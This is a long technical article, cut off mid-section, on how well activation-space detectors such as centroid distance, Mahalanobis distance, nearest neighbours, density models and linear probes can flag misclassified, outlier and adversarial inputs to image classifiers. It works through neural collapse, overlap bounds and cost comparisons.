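# Limits of activation-space methods for detecting misclassified and adversarial inputs

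## What activations are and which errors they can hide

A neural network that classifies images computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it outputs a label. Activation-space detection uses these activations to guess when the label is wrong. An engineer records the activations of inputs that the network classified correctly, then flags any later input whose activations look unlike the recorded ones. These methods require little extra computation because they use only numbers that the network already produces, and many of them work on a trained network without retraining it.

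Some inputs that the network misclassifies produce activations that look normal, so a detector that uses only those activations will miss them. How useful such a detector is depends on how often this happens and for which kinds of input.

### A small classifier and a simple detector

In *ShiftGuard*, for example, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a small and common image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network takes 3,072 numbers as input. Each layer computes new numbers from earlier ones, and the last layer before the output produces 512. If we treat these 512 numbers as coordinates, each image becomes a point h in a 512-dimensional space, called the feature space of that layer.

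In its last step, the network computes w_c · h + b_c for each of the ten classes, where w_c is a vector of weights and b_c is an offset for class c, and outputs the class with the largest result. The softmax function turns the ten results into probabilities, and people usually read the largest probability as the network's confidence. On 1,000 images outside the training set, this confidence averaged 98.1%, but the network classified only 92.4% of them correctly.

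Images of one class tend to lie near one another in feature space, and the region where the correctly classified ones gather is called the class cluster. Gogulapati located the clusters using another 1,000 images from outside the training set, 931 of which the network classified correctly. Gogulapati rescaled the 512 activation values to make them comparable, then averaged them over the correctly classified images in each class to find the cluster's centre point, or centroid. A new image's detector score is its distance from the centroid of the class the network predicted. More refined versions, such as the Mahalanobis distance, also account for the cluster's shape.

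On the 10,000 official test images the network made 708 mistakes. Their average score was 0.714, against 0.558 for the 9,292 correct images, so mistakes do lie farther out on average. But the two groups overlap a good deal, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an image. The share of errors above the threshold is the detection rate, and the share below it is the miss rate. The share of correct images above the threshold is the false-alarm rate. Gogulapati's counts work out like this:

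| Images flagged | Errors flagged (of 708) | Detection rate | Correct images flagged (of 9,292) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest 10% | 247 | 35% | 753 | 8% |
| Farthest 20% | 439 | 62% | 1,561 | 17% |
| Farthest 30% | 551 | 78% | 2,449 | 26% |
| Farthest 50% | 660 | 93% | 4,340 | 47% |

Catching nine errors in ten would also mean sending nearly half of the correct images for review. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1; the distance score here reached 0.822. These results come from one researcher, one dataset and one training run, so they are useful mainly as an illustration.

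### Three kinds of error, inside and outside the cluster

An ordinary mistake is a misclassified input of the same kind as the training data. For example, Gogulapati's network misclassified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. An outlier is an input unlike the training data, such as an object of a class missing from that data. No label the network can output is correct for such an object. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the network misclassify it.

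Each of these can land outside the cluster of the predicted class or inside it. Some invented cases for the ten-class network, where the prediction is always "cat":

| | Outside the cat cluster | Inside the cat cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | A blurred dog lands halfway between the dogs and the cats | A dog with a cat's colouring and pose lands among the cats |
| Outlier | A page of printed text lands far from all ten clusters | A fox lands among the cats |
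| Adversarial input | The alteration moves a dog just over the boundary | The alteration moves a dog all the way into the middle of the cats |

A distance detector may catch the errors in the left column. The right column holds the in-cluster errors. The division between the columns is partly a matter of choice, because the threshold sets the edge of a cluster. Of the 708 mistakes in Gogulapati's study, 48 were in-cluster errors if "inside" means the nearer half of all test images, and 461 were if it means the nearer nine-tenths.

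Outliers can have activations that look like those of ordinary inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then fed it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped so much with the cats' that a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Training to tell cats from airplanes and trucks does not reward features that separate cats from dogs.

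The evidence on adversarial inputs is mixed. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) altered CIFAR-10 images in 100 small steps towards a chosen wrong class and traced how the activations moved. They defined a successful attack as a path from the right class's region to the wrong one's, which is the case in the bottom right cell of the table. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, writing in *ERCIM News*, found that common attacks usually produce activations far enough from the classes' reference points for a detector to catch most of the attacks. However, they tested attackers who knew nothing about the detector and left better-informed attackers to later work.

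### Why training tightens clusters

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. This loss stays above zero even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so training keeps changing the activations long after that point.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this late phase for three network designs on seven image datasets. They gave the name neural collapse to what they found, which has four parts:

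- The activations of each class's training images shrink towards their average, the class mean, until the variation left within a class is negligible.
- The class means spread out symmetrically. Measured from the overall average μ, they approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes (−1/9 for ten classes). That is as far apart as C vectors can all be.
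- The weight vectors w_c line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- The network's decision comes to match a very simple rule: pick the class whose mean is nearest.

The fourth part follows from the others. When w_c points along μ_c − μ, with the corresponding offsets, the largest output belongs to the class with the largest product (μ_c − μ) · (h − μ). The squared distance from h to μ_c equals |h − μ|² − 2(μ_c − μ) · (h − μ) + |μ_c − μ|². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the class means are all equally far from μ. The class with the largest product is therefore the one whose mean is closest to h.

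A short argument also explains why the first part should happen. With the final weights held fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of the activations, so a network flexible enough to move every training image of a class to the class's average point can do so without raising the average loss. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites later theoretical work showing that the full collapsed arrangement is a global minimum of the loss under mild conditions. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the trend toward this arrangement appears across many network designs and tasks well before training has converged.

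Neural collapse describes training images, so it doesn't guarantee that the new images a detector sees will form the tight clusters that should make a stray point stand out. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured clustering separately on training and test images, including for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They divided the variance within classes by the variance between class means. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images, but stayed clearly above zero on test images for every combination of network and dataset. With more training images, the test clusters became tighter, while the training clusters, measured when training stopped, became looser.

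*Beyond the Class Subspace* also cites Haas and colleagues' observation that tightly clustered activations, close to collapse, make outliers harder to separate from normal inputs.

### Where misclassified test inputs land

Papyan and colleagues checked the nearest-mean rule on test images too, and the share of images for which the network's prediction differed from the class with the nearest training mean tended to zero. A misclassified test image therefore almost always lies nearer to the mean of the wrong class than to the mean of its own. But it could be only slightly nearer, in the gap between the two clusters rather than inside the wrong one.

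Pardo and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to reduce a classifier's hidden activations to two numbers, which they plotted as a map. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, misclassified inputs fell mostly between the class clusters or at their edges. For example, a handwritten 4 that the classifier read as a 2 sat between the region of the 4s and that of the 2s. However, a two-dimensional map discards most of the geometry, and this pattern was judged by eye rather than counted. Pardo and colleagues also warned that a severe enough corruption could produce activations typical of another class.

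Gogulapati's counts broadly agree with the map, as only 7% of the mistakes lay in the nearer half of the images. But the separation is far from clean, because the farthest tenth held just 35% of the mistakes. Ordinary mistakes seem to be concentrated at the fringe, where many correct inputs also lie, with a small share deep inside.

### Equal activations give equal scores

Suppose two inputs, x and x′, have exactly the same activations at some layer, so that h(x) = h(x′). Everything the network computes after that layer is a function of h, so the later activations, output probabilities and label are also the same for both inputs. A detector that reads only this layer and later ones is also a function of h, so it must give both inputs the same score. If the network misclassifies x but classifies x′ correctly, no threshold can flag x and pass x′, even with a better distance measure or more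 training data for the detector.

The argument also applies to confidence. As Li and colleagues point out, the network computes its output from the same last-layer features, so where those features coincide, methods based on the output fail along with methods based on distance. The argument holds only if all information passes through the layer in question. In a ResNet, all information passes through the 512 final activations, but shortcut connections carry numbers around some earlier layers, so two inputs could have the same activations at one of those layers and still differ later.

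In the running example, some different images must produce identical activations, because there are more possible images than possible activation vectors. An image of 3,072 colour values at 8 bits each takes 24,576 bits, while 512 activations at 32 bits each take only 16,384. Vision scientists call such images metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different stimuli that a given system processes as equivalent. Which inputs are metamers depends on the system, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) found that they differ between networks and biological senses. Most possible images are meaningless noise, however, so the counting doesn't establish that any real dog image shares its activations with a real cat image.

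High accuracy guarantees nothing about how visible a classifier's remaining errors are in its activations, as a construction by Hui and colleagues shows. It adds layers to any trained classifier so that the new last layer has a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. The extended network gives every input the same label as before, but every dog it calls a cat now has exactly the same last-layer activations as a correctly labelled cat. Within each predicted class, a detector reading that layer can only guess which predictions are wrong.

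Ordinary training can give outliers nearly the same activations as normal inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this problem "feature collapse" and proposes a training constraint that keeps activations sensitive to changes in the input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an outlier with the same activations as a normal input also has the same distance to every centroid and the same estimated density, so detectors that rely on these measures can't distinguish the two.

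*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a theorem about networks whose training data all come from one domain, such as a single type of medical scan. The theorem assumes that the features identifying the domain are independent of the other features, and that the network minimises an idealised loss which penalises any information in the activations beyond what the labels require. Under those conditions the activations keep no information about the domain, so an outlier that differed only in its domain features could not be detected from them. Real networks do not minimise that loss exactly, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency of training to discard domain information.

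### When the activations merely overlap

Identical activations for an error and a correct input are the extreme case. More often, errors and correct inputs occupy overlapping regions of activation space, and the overlap limits how well a detector can separate them using activations alone.

Let P be the distribution of activations for correct inputs and Q the distribution for errors. Choosing a detector and a threshold amounts to choosing a region A of feature space and flagging whatever lands there. The false-alarm rate is P(A), and the detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) that any region can achieve. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It follows at once that for every detector

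detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

This is a standard fact of hypothesis testing, which *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies to privacy attacks. The AUROC also has a ceiling, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives as 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For example, suppose that detector scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for correct inputs and mean m for errors. A threshold of 1.645 holds the false alarm rate at 5% and gives a detection rate of Φ(m − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUROC is Φ(m/√2), and the total variation distance between the two score distributions is 2Φ(m/2) − 1.

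| Gap m between the means | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 | 0 |

With 708 errors, as in Gogulapati's test, the detector with m = 3 would miss about 62 at this threshold. The detector with m = 1 would miss about 524, or roughly three in four, even though its AUROC is 0.76.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the AUROC can then be even more misleading. In the normal model, an AUROC of 0.822 corresponds to an m of about 1.3, which would give 46% detection at an 8% false-alarm rate. Gogulapati's distance score had that AUROC but detected 35%.

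The gap between any detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate also gives a lower bound on TV. Gogulapati also scored the test images by entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the ten classes. Flagging the fifth of images with the highest entropy caught 610 errors, or 86%, at a false-alarm rate of 15%, a gap of 71 points. The widest gap in the distance table is 51 points, in the 30% row. Entropy is a function of the same 512 activations, so TV at that layer must be at least about 0.71, allowing for sampling error. The distance score missed a good part of the difference between the two distributions, so a weak distance detector is poor evidence that the activations themselves overlap.

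Li and colleagues tried to measure the overlap for outliers more directly. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained a linear classifier on labelled activations of both normal images and outliers, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder outlier sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That term is a bit strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might have separated more, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty with hard outliers lies in the features.

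### What an earlier layer may still hold

Both arguments apply only to the layer the detector reads and the layers after it, so they do not show that the whole network has lost the difference between errors and correct inputs. When each layer depends only on the one before, the total variation distance between the two groups cannot grow from one layer to the next, so it is at least as large in earlier layers. At the level of pixels, a dog and a cat are plainly different pictures. In the construction by Hui and colleagues, the appended layers remove all information about mistakes, but the layers of the original network keep whatever information they had.

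It is less clear how much information survives in earlier layers of ordinary networks. In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) scored the activations at successive stages of a ResNet-18 on medical images. The outliers included images with artificial marks (a grey square or a white ring) and images with real differences, such as pacemakers when the training images had none. Different layers exposed different outliers, and the paper recommends running several detectors at different depths. Picking the best layer in advance would require knowing what the outliers will look like.

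## Scoring an input by its distance from known activations

Gogulapati's distance score belongs to a family of detectors that need no examples of errors. These detectors differ mainly in whether they represent a class cluster as a centre point, an ellipse, several overlapping ellipses, or the full list of recorded points.

### Building the detector

The steps are the same for all of them:

1. Choose a layer. Most recent work uses the last one before the output, which has 512 activations in a ResNet-18.
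2. Run the training inputs through the network and store the activations of those it classifies correctly, sorted by class.
3. Fit a model of each class to its stored activations.
4. Score a new input against the model of the class the network predicted, or against whichever class fits best.
5. Score a separate set of correctly classified inputs, kept out of the earlier steps, and place the threshold so that it flags a tolerable share of them, often 5%.

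The two options in step 4 give different results when the network classifies an image as a cat but its activations lie among those of dog images. Comparing the activations with those of cats flags the image, but comparing them with the best-fitting class does not. This should be rare at the last layer, where the network's decision is nearly equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest mean. It can happen more often at earlier layers.

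Step 5 needs held-out inputs because new images scatter more widely around the class means than training images do, as Hui and colleagues found. A threshold set on training images is therefore too low and causes more false alarms than planned. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With only 100, the standard error rises to about 2.2 points, which is a problem for anyone who wants a separate threshold for each class.

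A single threshold for all classes can put most of the false alarms on a few classes with wide clusters. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) set a 5% false-alarm rate for a network with 1,000 classes and found that the false alarms came from only 634 classes. If the false alarms had been spread at random, they would have come from about 900.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but a cluster is usually wider in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the cluster's own spread. For a class c with mean μ_c, the squared distance is

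D_c²(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each activation around its class mean and the covariance of each pair. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed one S for all classes together and scored an input by its smallest D_c² over the classes.

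For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and a class has mean (0, 0), variances 1 and 4, and no correlation. The squared distance of a point (x, y) is then x²/1 + y²/4. If the activations are normally distributed, the share of correct inputs with a squared distance above t is e^(−t/2). Setting this share to 5% gives a threshold of −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99.

| Activations | Squared distance | Correct inputs farther out | Flagged |
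|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 4% | Yes |
| (0, 2.5) | 1.56 | 46% | No |
| (2, 2) | 5 | 8% | No |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 78% | No |

The first two points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the cluster is narrower along the first axis, so the detector flags only the first. If the network misclassified the input at (2, 2), the detector would narrowly miss it. A threshold just under 5 would catch it but raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%. A misclassified input at (0.5, 1) would be much harder to detect because it looks more typical than 78% of the correct inputs, and any threshold low enough to flag it would flag that 78% too.

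With 512 normally distributed activations, the squared distance of a correct input averages 512, and the threshold that flags 5% of correct inputs is about 566. Almost no correct input lands close to the class mean, because small deviations in 512 directions add up. The detector still gives an input at the mean a score of 0, the least suspicious score possible.

The method assumes that each class's activations are normally distributed and that all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues justified this by the form of the network's last step. Under that assumption, the probability of class c given h depends on −D_c²(h)/2. When this is expanded, the term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class and cancels, which leaves a softmax of w_c · h + b_c with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c, the same form the network uses to compute its output. But clusters of other shapes are also compatible with that form, so a softmax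 layer is weak evidence that the clusters are normal.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, considered it implausible that all classes share one covariance. The output step compares directions, so each class's activations tend to stretch outwards from the origin along their own line, and clusters that stretch in different directions can't all have the same covariance.

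They then looked for another reason why the score worked. The squared distance is a sum of terms y_i²/λ_i, where y_i is the deviation along one principal direction of the cluster and λ_i is the variance in that direction. Dividing by λ_i means that a small deviation counts heavily if correct inputs hardly vary in that direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance and the other 503, and used photographs of house numbers as outliers:

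| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |

The outliers were detectable mostly by their unusual values in 503 directions that matter little for classification. Ordinary misclassified inputs come from the same distribution as correctly classified ones, so there is less reason to expect them to have unusual values in those directions.

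In Lee and colleagues' own tests, also with house numbers as outliers, the plain single-layer score detected only 54.5% of the outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 32.5% for the network's confidence. The detection rate rose to 92.3% when they first adjusted each image's pixels slightly to reduce its distance from the nearest class. However, they tuned their settings on 1,000 images from the same outlier set, which someone building a real detector would rarely have.

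### Scores that compare an input with individual training points

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a cluster. *Don't Collapse Your Features* describes the version that Sun and colleagues published in 2022, in which the score is the cosine distance to the k-th nearest training activation h_(k):

s(h) = 1 − cos(h, h_(k)).

A large value means few training inputs lie in that part of feature space. The method assumes only that the training set is dense enough to show where correct inputs lie. The formula does not use class labels, so an image that the network classifies as a cat can score as normal even if all its neighbours are dogs.

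Other versions use the neighbours' class labels. Lehmann and Ebner's *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* describes one of them, Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018), which checks whether the neighbours belong to the same class at every layer, then calibrates the result on held-out inputs. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks* (2017), used one layer and a simpler score, the share of the k nearest training images that belong to the predicted class. A low share makes the input suspicious. Some variants give closer neighbours more weight.

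Carrara and colleagues tested this on an older ImageNet network with k = 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class. When they set the threshold so that the false-alarm and miss rates were equal, both rates in their best configurations were about 15% for adversarial images and about 35% for ordinary mistakes. With a threshold that kept over 98% of correctly classified images, the detector still caught 40 to 50% of the adversarial images but only about 10% of the ordinary mistakes. The adversarial images that were hardest to detect often resembled the class the attacker had aimed for, such as a wine bottle altered to pass as a pop bottle.

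Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues applied to adversarial inputs in 2017, places a small bump around every training activation of the predicted class and adds up the bumps at the new point. With Gaussian bumps the density is proportional to

K(h) = (1/n_c) Σ_i exp(−|h − h_i|²/σ²),

where n_c is the number of training activations h_i in the class. A low value is suspicious. This score assumes that a single width σ suits the whole cluster. If σ is very small, only the closest few points count. If σ is very large, each term is close to 1 − |h − h_i|²/σ², and the average of these depends on h only through its distance from the class mean. The score then ranks inputs exactly as a centroid distance does, and all the extra computation has gained nothing.

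Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as we move outwards from a point. Ma and colleagues proposed it as a detector of adversarial inputs in 2018. In an m-dimensional region with evenly spread points, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^m. For the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the average of ln(r_i/r_k) is then about −1/m, which suggests the estimate

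LID(h) = −[(1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i/r_k)]⁻¹.

A point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7. If the distances are 11, 12, 13 and 14 instead, the LID is 8.5, because from a point outside a cluster all the neighbours are about equally far away. The detector relies on errors having a higher LID than correct inputs. But LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so an error surrounded by training points in the usual pattern gets a normal score.

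### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes each class by several normal distributions instead of one, so it can fit a cluster that is bent or split into groups. In 2018 Zheng and Hong, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, fitted a mixture to the activations of each class,

p(h | c) = Σ_k π_ck N(h; μ_ck, S_ck),

where π_ck is the weight of component k and N is the normal density with that component's mean and covariance. They flagged an input if its density under the predicted class fell below that class's threshold. The method assumes that a few components are enough to describe the cluster and that each has enough data to estimate its covariance. On CIFAR-10, against six attack settings in which the attacker knew the network but not the detector, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

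### What each score costs

For the running example, with 50,000 training images, ten classes and 512 activations, the approximate costs are:

| Score | Numbers to store | Multiplications per new image |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.27 million | 0.27 million |
| Gaussian mixture, three components per class | 7.9 million | 0.8 million |
| Kernel density, predicted class only | 25.6 million | 2.6 million |
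| Nearest neighbours | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |

LID takes about as much computation as nearest neighbours if it searches the whole training set, and less if it searches a sample. Either is manageable on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has more than a million training images. At 1,024 activations each, a full search takes over a billion multiplications for every new image. *ReMaD* (2026) rejects nearest-neighbour detection partly for this reason. Lehmann and Ebner replaced the search with a lookup of precomputed clusters, and report much faster scoring with similar detection performance.

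### Choices that change the result

The choice of covariance depends on how much data there is. Gogulapati fitted the centroids to fewer than 1,000 correctly classified images, or a little over 90 per class. Once their mean is subtracted, the points of a class can vary in fewer directions than there are points, so a separate 512 × 512 covariance for each class would have zero variance in about 420 directions and no inverse. Pooling the classes gives enough points for an inverse, but the variance estimates are still inaccurate. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates would range from about 0.06 to 3, and dividing by the smallest ones inflates the distances.

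The images used for the fit have an average squared distance of exactly 512, whatever the distribution of their activations. With normally distributed activations and so few images, new correct inputs would average nearly 1,200. A threshold set on the fitting images would therefore flag almost every new input, whether or not it was classified correctly. Fitting on all 50,000 training images would nearly eliminate the problem, because new correct inputs would then average about 517.

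When data are scarce, an engineer can add a small constant to every variance, keep only the directions with the most variance, or ignore the correlations and rescale each activation separately, as Gogulapati did. Carrara and colleagues reduced 1,024 activations to 256 and rescaled them to equal variance, which raised their accuracy on adversarial images from about 70% to 85%. But the discarded low-variance directions may include the ones in which Kamoi and Kobayashi's outliers stood out.

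Even with plenty of data, a shared covariance fits badly if the classes differ in shape. Müller and Hein traced much of this misfit to the length of the activation vectors, which in many networks varies far more than it would under a normal distribution. In one of these networks, the vision transformer SwinV2-B, short vectors got low distances even when they came from outliers. When Müller and Hein halved the length of the outliers' vectors, the detector accepted all of them, and it even accepted a vector of zeros. Very plain images, such as an all-black one, tend to produce short vectors, so this weakness matters in practice.

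They fix this by dividing each vector by its length before doing anything else. On a set of outliers cleaned of images from the training classes, this cut SwinV2-B's miss rate from 58% to 31% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, generalise the method by dividing by the length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all length 1. The best β differs between networks, and they propose a way to choose it from normal inputs alone, which usually did better than fixing β at 0 or 1.

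For nearest neighbours, the main choice is k. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes everything around it look normal. A large k reduces this effect, but if k exceeds the size of a small group within a class, correctly classified inputs from that group start to look isolated. *CORE* (2026) describes another problem in high dimensions, called hubness, where a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, making outliers seem closer to a cluster than they should.

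The best layer depends on the error. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated outliers better than the last layer did. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) compared layers on one network design and three datasets. Middle layers worked best against one simple attack and the last layer against another, while for two stronger attacks the best layer varied by dataset. Many detectors therefore combine several layers. Convolutional layers can also produce long activation vectors, because each channel outputs a grid of numbers. Lee and colleagues averaged each grid to a single number, which keeps the vectors short but discards where in the image a feature appeared.

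### How the scores fare in recent comparisons

Müller and Hein compared post-hoc detectors, which need no retraining of the network, on 44 ImageNet networks and eight CIFAR-100 networks. The table gives the average share of outliers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the ResNet-18 also listed on its own:

| Score | 44 ImageNet networks | 8 CIFAR-100 networks | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
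| Network's confidence | 53% | 62% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 51% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis | 43% | 53% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis, vectors at length 1 | 35% | 44% | 73% |

The Mahalanobis score with rescaled vectors does best on average, but the choice of network matters more than the choice of score. Plain Mahalanobis missed 20% of outliers on the best ImageNet network and 96% on the worst. Janiak and colleagues also found that the same detector could work well on one pretrained network and fail on another, and that a network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the detector would work. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work by Tajwar and colleagues in which no detector was best on every dataset. Anyone building a detector should therefore test several scores on the network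 they will use. A score that does well on average can still fail on unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

Recent studies offer less support for the other scores. According to Müller and Hein, nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work as a post-hoc detector on ImageNet-sized problems. Their comparison doesn't include kernel density or LID. In Craighero and colleagues' tests on adversarial inputs, where every detector combined several layers, Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than LID in 23 of 24 settings.

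All these comparisons concern outliers or adversarial inputs. For ordinary mistakes, confidence can instead outperform distance. In Gogulapati's experiment, centroid distance had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for the network's confidence, and adding distance to a combination of confidence and entropy made the result worse. The experiment was a single run with a simple distance, but together with Carrara and colleagues' results, it gives little reason to rely on distance alone for ordinary mistakes.

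### What a finer density model can recover

Some errors look typical only because the model of the cluster is too crude. Suppose the correctly classified cats form two groups, black cats around (−3, 0) and white cats around (3, 0), each with a variance of 0.25 in both directions. A single normal distribution fitted to all the cats has its mean at (0, 0), where there are no cats. A misclassified dog that lands there gets a squared distance of 0. A two-component mixture puts the same dog six standard deviations from the mean of either group, a squared distance of 36, and easily flags it. A nearest-neighbour score or a kernel density with a small σ would also catch it.

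A better description of the cluster can therefore catch errors that lie in gaps between groups of correct inputs, or in corners that the fitted ellipse covers but the data do not. The number of such errors is less clear, since the comparisons above don't include a count of them. If training has shrunk a cluster to a small round blob, it will have few gaps.

Craighero and colleagues give indirect evidence. They compared the Mahalanobis score with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a flexible boundary around normal data. Each method caught many adversarial inputs that the other missed. But even after the researchers combined three detectors at four layers, some adversarial inputs still lay among the normal ones in one setting they plotted.

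If the dog lands at (3, 0), in the middle of the white cats, a finer density model won't help detect it, because the density of correct inputs really is high there. More data would only increase the detector's confidence that the input is normal.

That doesn't always mean the activations are useless, because a density model of correct inputs doesn't account for where the errors lie. If all the errors in the earlier cluster with variances 1 and 4 fell within 0.2 of the point (0.5, 1), any Mahalanobis threshold that caught most of them would also flag roughly three-quarters of the correct inputs. A detector that flagged only that disc would catch every error while flagging 0.8% of the correct inputs. If the errors were instead distributed over the cluster in the same way as the correct inputs, no detector using this layer's activations could do better than chance. Telling these two cases apart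 requires labelled errors, because the correct inputs look the same in both.

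## Training a detector on labelled mistakes

An engineer who has kept examples of past mistakes can use them directly. The engineer marks each past prediction as right or wrong and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict the mark from the activations. The simplest probe is linear and computes the score

s(h) = v · h + a,

where training picks the weights v and the offset a so that errors tend to score high and correct inputs low.

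### Finding a direction inside the cluster

A probe can detect errors that a distance score treats as typical, provided the errors share a direction. Suppose the 512 activations of correctly classified cats are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Dogs mistaken for cats have the same distribution, except that their first activation is higher by 3. The squared distance from the centre averages 512 for the cats, with a standard deviation of 32, and 521 for the dogs, so by this measure most of the dogs are ordinary members of the cluster. With thresholds that flag 5% of the cats:

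| Score | Dogs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the centre | 9% | 0.58 |
| First activation alone | 91% | 0.98 |

The distance adds up deviations in all 512 directions, and random variation in 511 of them hides the shift in the one direction that distinguishes mistakes. A probe trained on labelled mistakes can find that direction.

A linear probe flags everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't pick out a small pocket of errors surrounded by correct inputs. A classifier with a curved boundary can, but it usually needs more examples. A single linear probe for all ten classes can also use only directions that errors in many classes share, and the direction from cats towards dogs probably differs from the direction from trucks towards cars.

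A linear probe on the activations can't even reproduce the network's confidence. With two classes, confidence is high near each class's cluster of activations and low midway between them, but a linear score rises steadily from one cluster to the other.

### How many mistakes a probe needs

The mistakes should come from images outside the training set, because a well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training images and clusters them more tightly than new ones. Collecting enough mistakes therefore requires many labelled images. Of the 1,000 images that Gogulapati set aside for fitting an error detector, the network misclassified only 76. At that rate, 1,000 mistakes would require about 13,000 labelled images, and a separate probe for each predicted class would need many more.

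A detector trained on too few mistakes overfits. In d dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate any d + 1 points in general position, even if their labels are random. A probe with 2,000 activations as input can therefore fit several hundred examples perfectly without learning anything about errors, so its accuracy has to be measured on held-out examples.

### One probe for four kinds of error

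*Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) trained probes on three existing networks, one each for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images. For each image, the probe's input combined the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, with the softmax probabilities sorted by size. Sorting puts the confidence in the same position whichever class the network predicts, so a linear probe can use it. On CIFAR-10, each image gave 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities, for a total of 2,058 numbers.

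Their probe was a linear support vector machine, or SVM. If z_i is the joined list for image i, and y_i is 1 for an error and −1 for a correct image, the standard SVM picks v and a to minimise

|v|²/2 + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(v · z_i + a)).

The sum penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term favours a wide margin between the two groups, and the constant C sets the balance between this term and the sum.

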